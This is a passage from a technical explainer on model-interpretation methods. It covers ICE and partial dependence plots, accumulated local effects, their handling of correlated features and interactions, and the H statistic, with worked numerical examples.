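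Centred curves show how large the differences between rows become, and derivative curves show where they arise. In the Boston model, the slopes are close to zero for every area when the average age is below about 60, but above 60 some are positive and others negative. In the simulated process where the sign of X3 reverses the effect of X2, the slopes for X3 differ mainly between −0.025 and 0.025, the narrow range in which X3 changes sign.

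Derivative plots need an extra step for tree-based models, whose ICE curves are flat between sudden jumps. Goldstein and colleagues smooth each curve before computing its slope, so the result depends partly on the smoothing. Molnar considers derivative plots slow to compute and rather impractical.

Palar and colleagues reduce the curves to numbers so that engineers can rank many design variables automatically. They take the standard deviation of each ICE curve and average these over the rows. In the three-row example, the standard deviations are 1, 0 and 1, so the average is about 0.67, while the measure based on the PD curve is 0. They also use the spread of these standard deviations to measure interaction, but this does not distinguish rows 1 and 3, which both score 1 although their slopes are opposite. A further measure, based on correlation, indicates whether an interaction only scales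 a feature's effect or changes its form.

### Depression treatments and white wine

In the depression trial, treatment has only two values, so each ICE curve is a line between a patient's predicted symptom scores with cognitive therapy and with paroxetine. The PD curve is flat, but the individual lines cross. Centring the lines shows the spread of three points in either direction. Goldstein and colleagues found the contrast between married and unmarried patients when they coloured the lines by marital status. Their model, a sum of many small trees, used treatment and 37 other features and explained about 40% of the variance in the training scores.

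ICE plots suit data from randomized trials unusually well. Because treatment is assigned at random, it is independent of the patients' other features, and the data are likely to include similar patients at both ends of a line. For each patient, the end for the treatment they did not receive shows the model's prediction of how they would have done on it.

DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *The Personalized Advantage Index*, made the same kind of prediction from the same trial with a regression model. They count 154 patients with final scores, two fewer than Goldstein and colleagues, and treat a difference of three points as clinically significant. In their model, the effect of treatment can depend on marital status, employment, stressful life events, personality disorder and earlier antidepressant trials. They predicted each patient's score under each treatment with the model trained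 on the other 153 patients.

One patient had a predicted score of 13.0 with cognitive therapy and 18.6 with paroxetine (lower is better). The patient was unmarried, which by itself favoured paroxetine. But unemployment, two earlier drug trials and the absence of a personality disorder favoured cognitive therapy, and they outweighed the effect of marital status. On a plot coloured by marital status, this patient's line would slope against the general trend for unmarried patients.

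Random assignment also let DeRubeis and colleagues compare the predictions with outcomes, which an ICE plot cannot do. For 92 patients, the model predicted an advantage of at least three points for one treatment. Those who received that treatment ended with scores 3.58 points lower, on average, than those who received the other. Across all 154 patients, the difference was 1.78 points and not statistically significant. Even the 3.58-point difference may be optimistic, because the model's features were chosen based on interactions found in the same patients.

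The other example is a neural network that predicts the quality of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines from 11 chemical measurements. Quality is the median score of three blind tasters on a scale from 1 to 10. The PD curve for pH is a rising line, which suggests that less acidic wines get better predicted scores. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the centred ICE curves by alcohol content and found this pattern mainly among the stronger wines. For many weaker wines, the predicted score falls as pH increases from its lowest values, then rises. No weak wines in the data have a pH in the range where the score rises, so the rise is an extrapolation, probably driven by the trend for strong wines.

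The predicted change in score between the lowest and highest pH varies from one curve to another by roughly 40% of the range of the scores. The derivative plot shows that the slopes differ most at low pH. Goldstein and colleagues caution that neural networks are very sensitive to their settings and offer these curves only as an illustration of what such a model can produce.

### A lineup test for additivity

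A model can learn an interaction from noise. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* lists noise, overfitting and limited data as possible reasons for ICE curves that differ between patients. The reason matters to a clinician who wants to know whether a treatment works differently for different people, but not to someone who only wants to know how f makes its predictions.

Goldstein and colleagues address this with a visual test that Buja, Wickham and other statisticians had developed for plots in general. Like a police lineup, it asks a viewer to pick the real plot from a set of decoys:

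1. Fit an additive model g*(x_S) + h*(x_C) to the data. Backfitting does this by alternately adjusting g* and h* to whatever the other leaves unexplained. Keep the fitted values and the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and fitted values.
2. Resample the residuals at random and add them to the fitted values. This produces an artificial target with an additive mean. If the noise is larger in some rows than in others, leave each residual in its row and flip its sign at random.
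3. Train the original learning algorithm on the artificial target and draw the ICE plot of the new model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 of these null plots.
5. Hide the real plot at a random position among them, and ask a viewer which of the 20 looks different.

The artificial targets contain no interaction between x_S and the other features, so any non-parallel curves in the null plots come from the noise and the learning algorithm. If the same is true of the real plot, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick therefore rejects additivity at the 0.05 level, even if the viewer does not know what an interaction would look like.

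In the lineup for the depression trial, the real plot was clearly identifiable. In the wine lineup, the real plot was one of the two most extreme, but a viewer could easily have confused it with the other, and Goldstein and colleagues conclude that there is "only modest evidence" of an interaction. The neural network's predictions therefore certainly show the contrast between strong and weak wines, but it is doubtful whether the contrast exists in wine itself.

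The test needs a viewer who has not seen the real plot before, which rules out an analyst who has been exploring it. A wrong pick does not show that the process is additive, since the viewer may have missed a real difference. The null plots are also only as good as the additive fit used to generate them. With a single viewer, a stricter significance level of 0.01 would need 99 null plots, each of which requires retraining the model.

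### Crowded plots and unnamed partners

With thousands of rows, ICE curves merge into a solid block. Common remedies are to make the lines transparent or draw only a sample. *SpICE* (2023), a paper on models of spatial data, describes software that always draws ten curves, one for each decile of the observed response. The paper considers the result oversimplified and recommends drawing transparent lines for a stratified sample, which takes rows from each of several groups.

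A simple random sample of curves can miss a small group. If 1% of rows respond differently from the rest, 50 randomly chosen curves have about a 60% chance of including none of them. Stratified sampling solves this only if the analyst already suspects which feature defines the group.

Colouring ICE curves by a second feature can reveal which feature is responsible for differences in their shape, which the curves alone do not show. In the Boston model, Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by whether an area's homes had more rooms than the median. The predicted price tended to rise with the homes' age in areas where homes had more rooms, and to fall in areas where they had fewer. Herbinger and colleagues find a similar split in a model of bike rentals, where the effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and other days.

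Colouring becomes less effective when several features are involved. *REPID* simulates 500 rows of

Y = 0.2·X1 − 8·X2 + 8·X2·1(X1 > 0) + 16·X2·1(X3 = 0) + noise,

where X1 is uniform between −1 and 1 and X3 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The slope in X2 depends on both of the other features:

| | X3 = 1 | X3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 ≤ 0 | −8 | 8 |
| X1 > 0 | 0 | 16 |

Each combination covers about a quarter of the rows. The PD curve has a slope of 4, which no row has. Colouring by X3 separates the slopes of −8 and 0 from those of 8 and 16, but each colour still contains two different slopes. Colouring by X1 puts −8 and 8 in one colour and 0 and 16 in the other, so the colours overlap. With the 13 features of the heart-disease data, each plot has 12 possible colourings, and it may be that none shows a clear pattern. Some methods group the curves automatically.

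A clear pattern can also be misleading, because a feature correlated with the true interaction partner sorts the curves even if f does not use it. For example, the split by marital status in the depression model could partly reflect another feature that differs between married and unmarried patients.

### Curve segments without data

ICE curves extrapolate as PD plots do, because both use the same predictions. The scikit-learn documentation warns that both methods create "absurd data points" when features are correlated. *RHALE* (2023), a paper on a variant of ALE, finds that ICE plots have the same limitations as PD plots in this case.

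ICE plots at least make some of the extrapolation visible. Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation in which no row has both features positive. The target is Y = 10·X1² + 1(X2 ≥ 0) + noise, and both features lie between −1 and 1. A third of the rows have two negative features, a third have only X1 positive, and a third have only X2 positive.

They trained a random forest on 1,000 such rows and drew the ICE curves for X1, with a dot on each curve at the row's observed value. The curves for rows with positive X2 have no dots to the right of zero, but they still rise there, roughly in proportion to X1², because the forest extrapolates the pattern from the rest of the data. The extrapolation is approximately right in this simulation because the data-generating process is additive. If X1 had a different effect in the empty quadrant, the training data and the curves would look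 the same.

Whether such behaviour is acceptable depends on the application, and Goldstein and colleagues note that different algorithms will probably extrapolate differently. Without the dots in the wine example, the upturn for weak wines would look like a finding. In another of their examples, a model of diabetes in 332 Pima Indians, the highest curves for skin thickness belong mainly to younger people, and the effect of thick skin on those curves is also an extrapolation.

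The dots are easiest to read when there are only two features, as in the simulation. Each curve has just one dot, and the rest of the curve is trustworthy only where similar rows have dots. Colouring the curves by the second feature shows which rows are similar. With 13 features, neighbouring curves may belong to very different patients, so a dot on one is little evidence that the other is trustworthy there.

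In the three-row example, the dots for x1·x2 and x1² are in the same places, but the ICE curves are three crossing lines for the product and three identical parabolas for the square. The curves differ only in segments without data.

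## Accumulated local effects: a curve built for correlated features

A PD curve averages entire ICE curves, while an ALE curve uses only the short segment of each ICE curve around that row's own value of the plotted feature. Apley, who published the method with Jingyu Zhu in 2020, designed it to avoid two errors that arise when features are correlated. PD plots evaluate f where there are no data, and marginal plots mix the effect of the plotted feature with the effects of features correlated with it.

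### Two errors in one example

Apley and Zhu illustrate both errors with the function f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2² on data where x1 and x2 are nearly equal. Suppose both features are uniform between 0 and 1. The function is additive, so the effect of x1 is a straight line with slope 1.

If a model reproduced the formula everywhere, the PD curve would be x1 + 1/3, which has the right slope. But PD at x1 = 0 uses predictions at points such as (0, 1), which are far from every row. Suppose a model is exact wherever there are data, but its prediction is 0.5 too high whenever x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.5. No test on real rows would detect the error. At x1 = 0, half of the rows have x2 above 0.5, so the PD value is 0.25 too high. The excess shrinks to zero at x1 = 0.5. This error in a region without data therefore reduces the PD curve's slope to 0.5 in its left half, while the slope in its right half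 stays at 1.

A marginal plot avoids that region because it averages f only over rows whose x1 is near the chosen value. In those rows x2 is close to x1, so the plot shows approximately x1 + x1², which rises by 2 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, twice the true effect. The marginal plot for x2 is almost the same curve, although one feature has a linear effect and the other a quadratic one.

### Averaging changes in the prediction

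ALE also averages over rows near the chosen value, but it averages changes in f instead of f itself. For a smooth f, the local effect of x_S is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_S, and the ALE curve is

ALE(x_S) = ∫ from z0 to x_S of E[∂f(X_S, X_C)/∂x_S | X_S = z] dz − constant.

The expectation is the average slope of f in x_S among rows where x_S equals z. The integral adds up these average slopes from z0, just below the lowest observed value, to x_S. The constant gives the curve a mean of zero over the data.

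In practice, differences in f across narrow intervals replace the derivatives, so the method also works for decision trees:

1. Cut the range of x_S into K intervals with cut points z0 < z1 < … < zK.
2. For each row, find the interval that contains its x_S. Predict once with x_S at the upper end of the interval and once with x_S at the lower end, leave the other features alone, and subtract.
3. Average these differences over the rows in each interval.
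4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the mean of the resulting curve over all rows.

If n_k is the number of rows in interval k, and k(x) is the interval that contains x, steps 2 to 4 give the uncentred curve

g(x) = Σ (k = 1 to k(x)) (1/n_k) · Σ (rows i in interval k) [f(z_k, x_C of row i) − f(z_(k−1), x_C of row i)].

Apley and Zhu place the cut points at quantiles, so that every interval has about the same number of rows. ALE needs two predictions per row however many intervals there are, so it requires much less computation than PD on a fine grid.

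*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes the calculation for a model of house prices. To estimate the effect of living area at 30 m², the method takes the houses of about 30 m², predicts their prices as if they had 31 m², and subtracts the predictions for 29 m². The number of rooms in each house stays the same in both predictions. A PD plot would also predict the price of a ten-room house with 30 m².

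Taking the difference within each row removes the correlated feature's own effect. For f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2², the difference for a row is

(z_k + x2²) − (z_(k−1) + x2²) = z_k − z_(k−1).

The x2² term cancels before averaging, so the correlation between x1 and x2 no longer matters. The running sum is x1 − z0, a line with slope 1. The same cancellation happens for every additive f, however correlated the features are, so ALE, like PD, recovers the correct shape of each one-feature function. ALE also gives the right slope for the faulty model above if the intervals are narrow, because no row moves far enough to reach the region where the model is wrong.

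The height of the centred curve is relative to the average prediction, so a value of −2 at x_S = 3 means that this feature's main effect puts the prediction 2 below average. Each interval uses different rows. In a curve for living area, the left end comes from small houses and the right end from large ones. Apley and Zhu therefore warn against reading the whole curve as the path of one row whose x_S rises from the minimum to the maximum. The curve does not show how f would behave if a small house's living area were raised to that of a large one.

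Categorical features need an extra step because ALE adds up changes between neighbouring values, and categories may have no natural order. Apley and Zhu order them by similarity. They measure how much the distributions of the other features differ between each pair of categories, then use multidimensional scaling to place the categories on a line that reflects these differences. In Molnar's model of bike rentals, this puts the cold months at one end and the warm months at the other. Unlike a PD plot of the same feature, the resulting curve depends on the order chosen.

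### The three-row example

For the product f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 and the rows (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the cut points −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 put one row in each interval:

| Interval for x1 | x2 of the row inside | f at upper end | f at lower end | Local effect | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

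The uncentred curve is 0, −1, −1 and 0 at the four cut points. Its mean over the three rows is −2/3, so the centred values are about 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67. The curve is U-shaped, while the PD curve of the same function on the same rows is flat.

The U comes from the correlation and the interaction together. If f stays the same but the dataset contains all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1, each interval holds three rows, with x2 = −1, 0 and 1. Their local effects are −1, 0 and 1, which average to zero, so the ALE curve is flat too.

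The function x1² gives the same predictions as x1·x2 on the three correlated rows, but its local effects are −2, 0 and 2, so its ALE curve is twice as deep. The two curves differ only because ALE evaluates f slightly outside the data, at points such as (−1.5, −1), though it extrapolates by no more than the width of an interval. As the intervals narrow, the curves approach x1²/2 for the product and x1² for the square, so they still differ. When two features always move together, the data cannot determine how f responds to one of them alone, and ALE then depends on what the model happened to learn just outside the data.

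### The product of two correlated features

The general case uses two standard normal features with correlation ρ and the same product. The PD curve of x1 is

PD(x1) = x1·E[X2] = 0.

For ALE, the local effect of x1 is ∂f/∂x1 = x2. Among rows where x1 equals z, the mean of x2 is ρz. Adding up these averages gives

∫ from z0 to x1 of ρz dz = ½ρ(x1² − z0²).

Since x1² has a mean of 1, centring turns this into

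ALE(x1) = ½ρ(x1² − 1).

With ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve is U-shaped, with values of −0.45 at x1 = 0 and 1.35 at x1 = ±2. With ρ = −0.9 it is the same curve upside down, and with ρ = 0 it is flat, although f is the same in all three cases. The centred marginal plot is ρ(x1² − 1), which is twice the ALE curve at every x1.

The U-shaped curve describes f correctly near the data. When ρ is positive, rows with a positive x1 tend to have a positive x2, so raising x1 a little tends to raise their predictions. Rows with a negative x1 tend to have a negative x2, so raising x1 a little tends to lower theirs. But the additive function 0.45·x1² has the same ALE curve as the product with ρ = 0.9, so a reader who sees only the curve cannot tell whether f contains an interaction.

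Apley and Zhu write that when features are dependent and interact strongly, it is unclear whether main effects mean anything at all, and they do not claim that theirs is the right one here. One could argue that the U is more revealing than a flat line, but they call the debate "largely academic" because nobody should interpret a main effect alone when interactions are strong. They therefore also plot the interaction itself, using second-order ALE.

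### Whether a main effect should depend on correlation

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this behaviour a serious defect. Her example is

f(x1, x2) = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2,

where x1 is normal with mean 10 and variance 4, and x2 is normal with mean 50 and variance 25. The slope in x2 is −0.5 + 0.1·x1. Averaged over all rows it is 0.5, so the PD curve of x2 is 210 + 0.5·x2 at any correlation. The slope of the ALE curve depends on the correlation:

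| Correlation of x1 and x2 | ALE slope at x2 = 40 | at x2 = 50 | at x2 = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Grömping objects that ALE's main effect includes part of the interaction, by an amount that depends on the correlation between the features. In her view, ALE has the same flaw as marginal plots, but in the slopes of f instead of its values, because the average slope varies with correlated features. ALE recovers the shape of a multiplicative function only when the features are independent, whereas PD does not require independence.

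Molnar takes a milder view in *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*. He finds the mismatch between the ALE curve and a linear model's coefficients unintuitive but not necessarily wrong, because it is less clear which effect an interaction belongs to when features are correlated.

The numbers in the table support both positions. With a correlation of −0.9, rows with x2 = 40 have an average x1 of 13.6 and a standard deviation of only 0.87. Their slopes are close to 0.86, and almost none has the PD slope of 0.5, which would require an x1 of 10. ALE therefore better describes how f responds to x2 in the rows that exist. But an analyst who compares one model's ALE curves in two populations may see a difference and wrongly conclude that the model treats the populations differently. Grömping's objection is strongest against reading an ALE curve as a property of f alone.

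### Does ALE solve PD's problem with interactions?

People often credit ALE with handling interactions as well as correlation. Kaczyńska, Sienkiewicz and Ślęzak (2025), in *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction*, list "the inability to accurately capture interactions between features" among the limitations of PD that ALE addresses, but the formula they give is for a single feature.

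The X1–X2–X3 process of Goldstein and colleagues, in which the sign of X3 reverses the effect of X2, is a direct test of this claim. X3 is independent of X2, so the slopes −5 and 5 are equally likely at every value of X2, and the average local effect is

−5 + 10·P(X3 ≥ 0 | X2 = z) = −5 + 5 = 0.

The ALE curve of X2 is flat, exactly like the PD curve, and hides the same effect.

When a feature is independent of the others, its ALE curve matches its PD curve, apart from height. The conditional distribution of the other features is then the same as their marginal distribution, so the average local effect at z equals the slope of the PD curve at z, and adding up these slopes gives back the PD curve's shape. A one-feature ALE curve therefore fails to show the same things as the PD curve in this case. Grömping uses this to approximate PD curves with fewer predictions. She shuffles the plotted feature's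 column, which removes its correlation with the other features, and then computes ALE.

When features are correlated, an interaction can change the shape of the ALE curve, but the curve does not show that an interaction caused it. Suppose that in the same process X3 depends on X2, so that P(X3 ≥ 0 | X2 = z) = (1 + z)/2. The average local effect is now 5z, so the ALE curve is 2.5·x2² plus a constant, a U whose ends are 2.5 above its middle. Every row's ICE curve is still a straight line with slope −5 or 5. An additive model containing 2.5·x2² would produce the same U.

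The experiments by Kaczyńska and colleagues do not test the claim about interactions. They study neural networks that predict links in a graph, where changing one node's features can alter the predictions for its neighbours. In their synthetic graph, a link from node u to node v forms with probability (x_u + x_v + 2)/4. This probability is additive in the two feature values, so the two features do not interact.

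PD has one advantage over ALE for finding interactions, because an analyst can draw the ICE curves behind a PD plot and ALE has no equivalent. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* points out that an analyst can check whether the effect differs between the rows in one interval, but the next interval contains other rows, so no single row has a curve.

### Models that extrapolate badly

The case for ALE is much stronger when features are correlated and the model is unreliable away from the data. Apley and Zhu tested this on their 200 points near the line x2 = x1. The target was X1 + X2² without noise, and the model was a regression tree with about 100 leaves, a size they chose by cross-validation.

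The tree made an error similar to that of the hypothetical model above. Its predictions were much too high in the empty corner where x1 is small and x2 is large, which made the PD curve of x1 much too high around x1 = 0.2. Errors in the opposite corner made the PD curve of x2 too low at small values. The two marginal plots were also wrong and nearly identical. The ALE curves were close to the true line and the true parabola.

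A single tree might be an unlucky case, so they repeated the test with a noisy target, generating 50 datasets of 200 rows and training a neural network with ten hidden units on each. All 50 pairs of ALE curves were close to the truth. Many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use, even though the networks' cross-validated r², the share of variance they explained in held-out rows, was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed.

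Both tests use an additive target, so the correct ALE and PD curves are the same. The tests show that ALE handles extrapolation better than PD, but they don't test either method on interactions.

Grömping's simulations with an interaction partly support the method she rejects. She trained two random forests on 2,000 rows from her example. One could consider only one randomly chosen feature at each split, and the other could consider both. When the correlation between x1 and x2 was −0.9, both forests explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. On a grid covering all combinations of x1 and x2, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, respectively, compared with 0.04 for a linear model with the correct formula.

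In the worse forest, the ICE curves for x2 rise slightly near their dots and fall elsewhere. The PD curve averages mostly over the falling parts and is almost flat. The ALE curve adds up the rising parts and has roughly the correct slope in the middle of the range, though it falls slightly at the ends, where data are scarce. Grömping still doubts that ALE always estimates something reasonable, and recommends PD plots with ICE curves and dots.

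### Feeling temperature and bike rentals

Apley and Zhu also compared the two plots on a real dataset of 17,393 hourly bike rental counts from Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a neural network to predict the counts from 11 features, including month, temperature, humidity, wind speed and "feeling temperature", which adjusts the temperature for conditions such as humidity and wind. The network had a cross-validated r² of about 0.90.

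The ALE curve for feeling temperature rises to a peak at about 26 °C and then falls. The PD curve for the same network rises throughout, even above 40 °C. Apley and Zhu attribute the difference to extrapolation, since PD at 40 °C requires predictions for hours such as a January night with a feeling temperature of 40 °C. They prefer the ALE curve because it agrees better with the common-sense expectation that few people want to cycle in extreme heat.

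Common sense is weaker evidence than the known formulas in the simulations. The network also takes actual temperature as an input, so the curve for feeling temperature shows only the effect of changing how warm it feels at a fixed actual temperature. The network could split the effect of riders' preference for mild weather between the two features in many ways. The ALE curve does establish that, for hours that already felt hot, a slightly higher feeling temperature lowers the network's predicted rentals on average. The PD curve may be an equally correct average of the network's predictions, but it includes many hours that could never happen.

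PD and ALE plots can look similar even when features are strongly correlated. Grömping modelled the fuel economy of 392 cars, where engine displacement has a correlation of 0.95 with the number of cylinders and 0.90 with horsepower. For a random forest, the PD and ALE curves of the four most important features were fairly similar. The curves differed most clearly for horsepower in a linear model with interactions. Grömping suggests this is probably because the linear model extends its interactions to cars that do not exist, such as those with a small engine and very high horsepower, while the forest's predictions stay flat there.

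### Choosing the intervals

The number of intervals determines how local an ALE curve is. With a single interval over the whole range, step 3 averages f(z1, x_C) − f(z0, x_C) over all rows, which is the difference between two PD values. The extrapolation is then as severe as in a PD plot. In the three-row example, one interval from −1.5 to 1.5 gives local effects of −3, 0 and 3, which average to zero, so the U disappears.

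With many intervals, each average depends on few rows, so the curve becomes shaky. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot* recommends using fewer intervals in that case, but notes that this can also smooth away real detail and that no setting is perfect. For the bike data, Apley and Zhu used 100 intervals, with about 174 rows in each.

Quantile cut points put the same number of rows in each interval, so the intervals can differ in width. If a feature has many low values and a few very high ones, the last interval may cover a large part of the axis. The feature value then changes a lot between the two predictions for each row in that interval, which can cause the extrapolation that ALE is meant to avoid.

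Heiß and colleagues derive how the random error depends on the number of intervals. With n rows split equally among K intervals, the variance of each average local effect is K/n times the variance of the differences within the interval. The differences vary between rows only if the plotted feature interacts with another feature in the model. Without interactions, one row per interval is enough. In their simulations, the error for features without interactions dropped sharply to almost nothing once there were as many rows as intervals. With fewer rows than intervals, some intervals are empty and have no average to add.

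The X1–X2–X3 process shows when the factor K/n matters. Crossing X3 = 0 changes the noise-free value by 10·X2, which averages to zero over all rows, so the true ALE curve of X3 is flat. An estimate from 1,000 rows has a false step at zero, and its typical size depends on how many rows contribute to it:

| Estimate for X3 | Rows behind the step | Standard error of the step |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 1,000 | 0.18 |
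| ALE, 10 intervals | 100 | 0.58 |
| ALE, 100 intervals | 10 | 1.83 |

For X2, the number of intervals hardly matters. The function is linear in X2, so the differences shrink as the intervals narrow, and the random error in the curve's total rise is about 0.32 for both PD and ALE. Fine intervals are therefore riskier for tree-based models, whose predictions change in jumps.

### Errors from the model and errors from the estimate

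Heiß and colleagues show that an ALE curve has the same sources of error as a PD curve, plus a bias from using intervals of finite width.

One of their simulations has both an interaction and a correlation of 0.9. The true function is x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, with standard normal features. The correct PD curve of x2 is x2²/2 plus a constant. The correct ALE curve is steeper, 0.95·x2² plus a constant, because the local effect x2 + x1 averages 1.9·x2. They trained models with XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, on 80% of the rows, computed the curves on the other 20%, and compared each curve with its own correct version. The mean squared errors for x2 were:

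| XGBoost model | Rows in total | PD error | ALE error |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuned | 1,250 | 0.167 | 0.039 |
| tuned | 10,000 | 0.123 | 0.005 |
| overfitted on purpose | 1,250 | 0.389 | 0.602 |
| overfitted on purpose | 10,000 | 0.270 | 0.078 |

For the tuned models, ALE had a much smaller error than PD. More data reduced the PD error only a little, because most of that error was bias from the model, and new rows fall mainly where there are rows already. The choice of model made a larger difference. With 1,250 rows, the PD error was only 0.009 for a tuned additive model that included terms for pairs of features, which matches the form of the true function.

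The ranking reverses for the overfitted model with 1,250 rows. Its ALE curve used 250 held-out rows and about 100 intervals, so each average came from two or three rows. When Heiß and colleagues used all 1,250 rows for both training and plotting, the variance of the ALE curve fell from 0.60 to 0.10, while the variance of the PD curve hardly changed. Using the training rows is therefore even more advisable for ALE than for PD. Cross-validation worked about as well here.

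When features are independent, ALE has this extra variance with no benefit to offset it, because both methods estimate the same curve. Heiß and colleagues also used the five-feature test function with the term 10·sin(π·x0·x1), whose features are all independent. For one of the two features in that term, the variance of the curve from a tuned model on held-out rows was 0.028 for PD and 0.094 for ALE. For an overfitted model, it was 0.11 for PD and 4.66 for ALE.

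## Finding which features interact

A feature whose ICE curves cross interacts with at least one other feature, but the plot does not show which one. In the heart-disease data, each of the 13 features could interact with any of the other 12, which makes 78 pairs to consider. An analyst can plot two features together, calculate the strength of each interaction, or divide the rows into groups whose curves have the same shape.

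### Plotting two features together

A two-feature PD plot sets both features to chosen values in every row and averages the predictions:

PD(x1, x2) = E[f(x1, x2, X_C)],

where X_C stands for all the other features. The result is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map or contour plot. As Britton (2019), in *VINE*, notes, such a plot shows main effects and interactions at once. For f = x1 + x2 the surface is a tilted plane, and for f = x1 + x2 + 0.2·x1·x2 it is a slightly twisted one, which is hard to tell apart by eye. Subtracting the two one-feature PD curves leaves only the interaction and a constant.

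Second-order ALE removes the main effects as part of the calculation. It uses the difference of differences from the house-price example, but calculates it locally:

1. Cut the range of each feature into intervals. Together, the intervals form a grid of rectangular cells.
2. For each row, predict at the four corners of its cell and leave the other features alone. Take the change in f across the cell in x1 at the upper end of x2, and subtract the same change at the lower end of x2.
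3. Average these second differences over the rows in each cell.
4. Add up the averages, starting from the corner of the grid where both features are lowest.
5. Subtract the surface's own one-feature ALE curves, and then its mean.

If the two features do not interact, every second difference is zero and the plot is blank. Step 5 is needed because the running sum in step 4 also contains functions of single features. For the product x1·x2, the sum is (x1 − a)·(x2 − b), where a and b are the lowest cut points. Multiplying this out produces terms that include −b·x1 and −a·x2, which are not part of the interaction.

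Apley and Zhu drew a second-order ALE plot for their neural network of bike rentals, with hour of day on one axis and weather on the other. Weather is coded from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The interaction ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals an hour, almost as wide a range as the main effect of weather. Bad weather reduces rentals most at rush hour and other times when many people cycle.

The plot is easy to misread without the main effects. Around midnight, its values rise as the weather gets worse, as if people preferred to cycle in the rain at night. Suppose that the worst weather lowers rentals by 100 on average, but by only 20 at midnight, when few people cycle anyway. The main effect is then −100, so the interaction at midnight must be +80 to give a total of −20. When Apley and Zhu added the main effects back, predicted rentals fell with worsening weather at every hour. They suggest using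 the version with main effects to see the joint effect of two features, and the version without them to judge the size of the interaction. Based on the pattern, they also suggested that a multiplicative model might fit better, in which case taking logarithms would remove at least part of the interaction.

### Cells without data

Correlated features leave many cells of the grid empty. With three intervals for each feature, the three-row example has nine cells. The three on the diagonal contain one row each, and the six off the diagonal contain none. For f = x1·x2, the second difference in the first diagonal cell is

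(0.25 − 0.75) − (0.75 − 2.25) = 1,

and it is also 1 in the other two. For x1² it is 0 in all three. The plot therefore distinguishes the two functions, again by evaluating f just outside the data, at corners such as (−1.5, −0.5).

The running sum also needs a value for each empty cell. Apley and Zhu use a weighted average of up to ten of the nearest cells that contain data. Here the filler for the product is 1, which happens to be correct, but a model that equalled x1·x2 near the diagonal and differed elsewhere would produce exactly the same plot. Their software can cover empty cells with black rectangles so that readers do not interpret them. They also prove that the filler does not affect the plot where there are data if the empty cell lies outside the region the data points enclose, but this proof does not cover empty cells inside that region.

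Correlation also changes the interaction that second-order ALE reports. For the product of two standard normal features with correlation ρ, Apley and Zhu give the interaction as

x1·x2 − ½ρ(x1² + x2²).

The PD interaction term is x1·x2 at any correlation. As the correlation ρ approaches 1, the ALE interaction term approaches −½(x1 − x2)², which is zero wherever x1 = x2. In that limit, all real rows have x1 = x2, so the main effects account for all their predictions and the interaction is nonzero only where there are no rows.

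### Computing cost

A two-feature PD plot needs K² × n predictions, where K is the number of grid values per feature and n is the number of rows. Second-order ALE needs 4 × n, one for each corner of each row's cell, however fine the grid is. For the bike data, with 17,393 rows and K = 100, PD needs about 174 million predictions and ALE about 70,000. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, a PD interaction plot took about 8 minutes and an ALE interaction plot less than 1 second. The model's 11 features form 55 pairs, so plotting every pair would take more than seven hours with PD and less than a minute with ALE.

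A fine grid still makes two-feature ALE estimates noisier, because each cell contains few rows. With 100 intervals per feature, the grid has 10,000 cells, so these data would provide fewer than two rows per cell on average, compared with about 174 rows per interval in a one-feature ALE plot.

### Friedman and Popescu's H statistic

Instead of looking at 55 surfaces, an analyst can start with one number per feature or pair. Friedman and Popescu's H statistic measures how much of the variation in the predictions is left after removing the PD of feature j and the joint PD of all the other features, written −j:

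H_j² = Σ [f(x) − PD_j(x_j) − PD_−j(x_−j)]² / Σ f(x)².

Both sums run over the rows, and each function is first centred to have mean zero. If feature j has no interactions, f is the sum of the two PDs and H is 0. A second version measures a particular pair, j and k, by comparing their two-feature PD surface with their two PD curves:

H_jk² = Σ [PD_jk(x_j, x_k) − PD_j(x_j) − PD_k(x_k)]² / Σ PD_jk(x_j, x_k)².

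When a model has only two features, the two versions are the same. In the three-row example, the predictions of x1·x2 are 1, 0 and 1, or 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3 after centring. Both PD curves are zero everywhere, so subtracting them leaves the centred predictions unchanged. The numerator and denominator are therefore both 2/3, and H = 1. For x1², the PD of x1 accounts for all the variation, so H = 0, even though the two functions agree on every row.

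The pairwise version of H shows which two features interact. In Goldstein and colleagues' process with features X1, X2 and X3, the sign of X3 reverses the effect of X2. H is 1 for the pair X2 and X3 and 0 for the other two pairs.

Herbinger and colleagues point out that H has the same extrapolation problem as PD and that there is no clear threshold for a high value. The second problem comes from dividing by the total variation. In the same process, H² for X2 against all other features is 0.998. If the coefficient of X1 were 20 instead of 0.2, H² would fall to 0.06, even though the interaction between X2 and X3 would not change. Estimated values are also rarely zero. In one of Herbinger and colleagues' simulations, H was above zero even for a feature that had no influence on the target and was independent of the other features.

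### ALE-based importance

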